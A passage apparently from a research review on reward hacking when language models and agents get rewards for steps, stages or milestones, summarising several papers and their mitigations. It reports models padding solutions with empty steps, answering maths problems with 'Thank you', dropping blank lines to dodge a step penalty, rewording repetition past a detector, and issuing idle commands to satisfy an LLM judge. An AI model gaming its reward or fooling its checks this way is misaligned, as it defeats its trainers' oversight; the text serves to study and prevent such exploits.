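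Details also change in retelling. In Google DeepMind's (2020) version of the brick story, the agent earns a reward for height instead of a fixed reward above 3 cm. Dharna and colleagues give the hallucinating agent's success rate as 40%, but it was about 30% in the original paper. Krakovna calls the points for targets in CoastRunners a shaping reward, which suggests the researchers added them, but they were part of the game's own score.

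None of these reports shows how often exploits occur. Krakovna mentions a list of around 60 examples of agents that met an objective without achieving what their designers wanted, but the list doesn't count the training runs in which nothing went wrong. People are more likely to report a strange or funny failure than an ordinary one. But many failures are never published. Dharna and colleagues say that such accounts mostly circulate informally, and that 16 of their 26 accounts had not been documented before.

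The cases also can't show whether hierarchy raises the risk. Dharna and colleagues give 18 of their accounts to exploits and the behaviour of large pretrained models, and none of those 18 involves a parent that calls subtasks. The arm in the brick case and the NetHack agent in *Motif* also each had a single policy. This may only reflect which kinds of agents researchers train most often.

Hierarchy could raise or lower the risk. Each subtask with its own reward adds another completion test that may be wrong, but a parent policy trained only on the task's own reward may learn to avoid a faulty subtask. To measure the difference, researchers would have to train hierarchical and ordinary agents on the same tasks with the same faulty completion tests and count the exploits over many runs.

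## Evidence from language models trained with rewards for steps and subgoals

A language model may write dozens of steps to solve a maths problem or fix a program, but checking the final result gives only one reward. Researchers therefore often reward the steps as well. These rewards may come from a process reward model, which is a second neural network trained to score each step of a solution, or from rules that check whether an agent has finished a stage such as reproducing a bug.

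Each step then resembles a subtask with a pseudo-reward, and the judge acts as its completion test. However, there is usually no hierarchy. One model writes every step, and no parent policy can stop calling a subtask that earns reward without helping with the overall task. The training program also typically adds up the rewards from all later steps, so the value estimates include rewards earned after a step ends, and the model can collect more reward by exiting repeatedly. In many systems the model also decides where a step ends, for example by leaving a blank line.

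### Rewards for needless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. Training with both rewards lowered accuracy to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data.

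The solutions had become longer and contained many more steps. One solution, to a question about a number sequence, began with headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no calculations. It ended with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the sum. The solution's return was 146, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

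Gao and colleagues' training method helps to explain the judge's mistakes. A larger model completed each unfinished solution eight times, and a step was labelled correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A needless step can easily pass this test because the larger model can ignore it and carry on, so the label doesn't measure whether a step brought the solution closer. Six needless steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4 points, more than the correct answer does.

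The model could have padded its solution and still given the right answer, like the earlier agent that completed a subtask 48 times before finishing the task. The fall in accuracy shows that it did not learn to do both.

Two common ways to discourage long answers did not remove the incentive to pad them. Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps or copies of existing steps to a solution and compared the returns. With a penalty for every step, padded solutions could still get a much higher return than the original. Averaging the scores over the steps also failed, because enough copies of a high-scoring last sentence raised the average.

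### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways of changing the step rewards. Let pₖ be the judge's score for step k of a solution with K steps. The first method, Clip, subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.12 loses 0.78. No step can earn a positive reward, so extra steps never add to the return.

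The second method, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

- rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ = pₖ for the second-to-last step
- rₖ = 0 for the last step, where the reward for a correct answer takes over

From any step k before the last, the remaining rewards add up to

(pₖ − pₖ₊₁) + (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ₊₂) + … + p_K₋₁ = pₖ

For the whole solution, the sum is p₁. It can't exceed 1, however many steps the model writes.

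Delta's sum telescopes like that of potential-based shaping, but Delta subtracts in the opposite order and so loses the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. After the terms cancel, potential-based shaping leaves a value that is the same whichever step the model chooses, whereas Delta leaves the chosen step's score. A needless step that scores 0.98 therefore still has an advantage of 0.18 over a necessary one that scores 0.80. The necessary step is better only if it raises the chance of a correct answer, worth 5 points, by more than 3.6 percentage points.

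The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks the most likely next word, then when it samples words according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely words | Sampled words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
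| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both methods clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less certain that they make the step scores useful. Across six models, combining Clip and Delta raised accuracy on sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points over training with a reward for correct answers alone. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. Gao and colleagues report one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

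### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the collapse on adding up the scores at all. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. One of their training examples shows the difference. The model wrote three steps of planning and six of calculation, some of them wrong, and this judge could give negative scores:

| Step | Content | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum rule |
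|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Calculation | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Calculation | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Calculation | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Calculation | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Calculation | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes all three planning steps more likely and all six calculation steps less likely, including the correct ones. The model therefore learns to plan without solving the problem. Under the minimum rule, every step up to the worst one has a return equal to the lowest score, and later steps have a return of 0. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so padding a solution doesn't increase its reward.

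In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation. They multiply each score pᵢ by the weight

exp(−pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−pⱼ/T)

and then add up the results as usual. With a small T, such as their 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the correct answer. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule and step scores alone, the model reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% it reached with rewards for correct answers alone. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems to the minimum rule raised accuracy to 53.3%.

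The comparison between sum and minimum is strong evidence that the sum caused the early collapse, since both used the same judge. The higher final scores are weaker evidence. Almost all of the five-point lead over training on correct answers comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, so any later decline would not show.

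A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), credits the minimum rule with suppressing reward hacking and mentions the models that only plan. But the original paper reports that every run trained on step scores alone eventually exploited them, even with the minimum rule. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at training step 270, when the step rewards rose and the number of correct answers dropped sharply.

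### Too few steps

In these late failures, the model had learned to answer a maths problem with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a sentence with no mistake in it gets a high score even if no solution follows. Under the minimum rule, a single sentence that scores 0.9 earns a higher reward than a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.6.

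This is an early exit, and the rule that removed the reward for needless steps did not prevent it. Cheng and colleagues consider the failure inevitable with this type of judge, but rewards for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the model could reduce the number of steps without shortening the text. An earlier version of their program subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The program used blank lines to identify new steps. The model stopped writing blank lines, so the judge received the whole solution as one long step. In terms of subtasks, the policy controlled the exit condition and stopped triggering it. They fixed this by making the subtraction independent of the number of steps.

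Checking final answers does not always prevent repetition either. In a run with doubled step rewards, the checker first marked highly repetitive solutions correct at training step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. The checker accepted these long solutions because they ended in the right answer. When Cheng and colleagues gave such solutions no reward, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

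### Agents that perform for the judge

Agents that use software tools work in longer stages, which are closer to the subtasks in earlier sections. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix bugs and carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. The agent explores the task and writes a plan. Another language model then turns the plan into stages with formal conditions written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. After the run, a program assigns each action to a stage and checks whether each stage's conditions hold when that stage ends.

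Code can check some of the conditions directly, but a language model has to judge the others. Wang and colleagues worried that the agent would learn to get this model to mark conditions as met without doing the work. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent could run the same test command several times without changing anything.

They therefore added a penalty for individual commands. It can never become a bonus, so an agent can avoid it but can't accumulate reward from it. Six rules trigger the penalty, including rules against running the same command three times in a row, printing a fixed text, waiting, and rerunning a command in the same stage when nothing has changed in between.

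They also limited the stage reward. The outcome of the run counts as +1 or −1, and so does the stage. The reward for a step is

outcome + c × stage

where c is 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. If a rule flags the step, its reward becomes −1, unless it was already lower:

| Step | Run succeeded | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage passed | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Stage failed | 0.5 | −1.2 |
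| Flagged, stage passed | −1 | −1 |
| Flagged, stage failed | −1 | −1.2 |

An unflagged step in a successful run always receives a higher reward than any step in a failed one, so passing stages can't make up for failing the task. The penalty for a flagged command is 1.5 to 2.5 points in a successful run, but only 0.2 in a failed run if the stage passed, and zero if the stage failed too.

Rescaling also weakens the limit on stage rewards. For steps from the same kind of stage across many attempts at one task, the program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails, no commands are flagged, and half the steps belong to passed stages, the rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 become +1 and −1, just as they would if c were 1. When all attempts fail, the judge's verdicts therefore determine what the agent learns, whatever the cap. A separate rule limits the verdicts'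 influence more than the cap does. If some attempts succeed but fewer than 75% do, the program ignores stage rewards and command penalties and uses only the outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested the command penalty by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the version trained with the penalty fixed 56.0% and the other fixed 49.4%. Without the penalty, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with commands that printed a fixed text or reread the same file. Its repeated commands rose by 66.8% over the untrained model, while they almost disappeared in the version trained with the penalty.

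This exploit was observed in training, and the two versions differed only in the penalty. However, the count includes only behaviour that the rules detect, so the agent may have found other ways to raise the judge's scores. Even the exploiting agent fixed more than the 44.0% it fixed before training, so a rising success rate does not rule out this problem. Wang and colleagues did not test the limit on stage rewards separately.

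An agent can also pass a stage because the stage's condition is too weak. In one test task, the agent had to generate legal chess moves using text-replacement rules. After 80 training updates, a larger version of the agent passed five of its six stages but only two of the four final tests. Its solution still allowed castling out of check, because the plan required only that the squares were empty and the right to castle remained.

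The agent writes the plan itself, so it could make the stages easy. Wang and colleagues remove the direct incentive to do so by training the planning phase only on the final outcome. They also used another language model to check 5,912 of the judge's verdicts on stages, and it marked 4.8% as wrong. As with the detectors in Crafter, this average error rate doesn't show how often the judge accepts the behaviour that training favours.

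### Loops inside a subgoal

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model that more closely resembles a hierarchical agent. The model proposes a subgoal, such as finding a second roll of toilet paper, and acts until it judges the subgoal complete. The program then replaces the detailed history of that subgoal with a short record, and the model proposes the next one. The same model therefore acts as the parent, the low-level policy and the completion test.

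Completing a subgoal earns no reward, so the model can't gain reward by declaring success too early or too often. Finishing the task earns 10 points, and the other signals are penalties of 0.1. One penalty applies when the same action has produced the same observation three times within a subgoal. Diao and colleagues describe such loops as a common failure, but they are not an exploit, because the model gains nothing by repeating an action that doesn't work.

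The count resets with each new subgoal because an action that was useless earlier may be useful later. The model might therefore avoid the penalty by ending a subgoal and proposing the same one again.

In the household simulation ALFWorld, a model with 3 billion parameters completed 96.1% of tasks with all the penalties and 90.3% without them. It took an average of 16.5 steps with the penalties and 20.7 without. This comparison removed the loop penalty together with the penalties for badly chosen subgoals, so it doesn't show how much the loop penalty contributed. In a separate comparison, success rates fluctuated more late in training when the penalty began at the first repetition than when it began at the second.

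Diao and colleagues also give an example of a subgoal that ended too soon. A version of the agent without the written self-check before each decision had put one roll of toilet paper in its place and was looking for another. It switched to the subgoal of putting the second roll away before it had found one, and failed the task. The subgoal ended early because the model misjudged its progress, not because exiting early was rewarded. Better judgement of completion can fix this kind of error, but an agent that is rewarded for exiting early has a reason to keep doing it.

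### Milestones for phone, web and coding agents

Other designs from 2026 reward milestones under rules meant to stop agents from earning the same reward repeatedly. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo et al., 2026) trains agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. A language model extracts a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from a successful run and updates the list when the agent finds a better route. A pointer marks the next milestone. When a description of the agent's action is similar enough to that milestone, the agent earns a reward and the pointer moves on, so the agent can match each milestone only once and only in order. In a successful run, only the matching steps earn a milestone reward. In a failed run, every step also earns the share of milestones reached, so reaching three out of four adds 0.75 to each step's reward before weighting.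 Repeating an old milestone doesn't raise this share.

The test compares descriptions of actions, not the resulting screens, so it could accept an action that had no effect. Zheng and colleagues also reward the final outcome and reduce the weight of the milestone reward during training. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 44.0% of tasks, compared with 39.7% when trained on outcomes only and 36.2% with a reward for every step. These results show that the milestones helped, but there was no comparison without the pointer, so we can't conclude that it prevented an exploit.

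*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as picking up an object or moving to a web page closer to the right product. Its detector uses only the current state, the action and the next state, so on its own it would count a second pickup of the same object, as in the taxi variant with endless pickups. Any limit on repetition has to come from another part of the training method.

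*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards coding agents for differences in potential. One part of the potential measures how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. A file counts 0.2 when its name appears in search results and 1 when the agent reads it. The program keeps the highest value, so reading the file again adds nothing. The other part rises when failing tests begin to pass and falls when passing tests break, so an agent that breaks a test and then repairs it earns no net reward.

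When the agent writes a whole program from scratch, this cancellation is no longer exact. The potential is then the number of tests passed, and Cui and colleagues limit the change counted per step to a gain of 3 or a loss of 6. If one edit breaks ten tests, the agent loses only 6, but it gains 10 by repairing them in four edits, three tests at a time and then the last one. The cycle nets 4, or 0.4 points after weighting.

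The agent may still not learn this cycle, because the program trains each step mainly on its own change in potential and adds only a fifth of later changes, discounted by 0.9 per step. The edit that breaks the tests therefore scores −0.44 even when the repairs follow immediately. Giving the edit so little credit for later repairs discourages the cycle, which the clipped potential no longer does.
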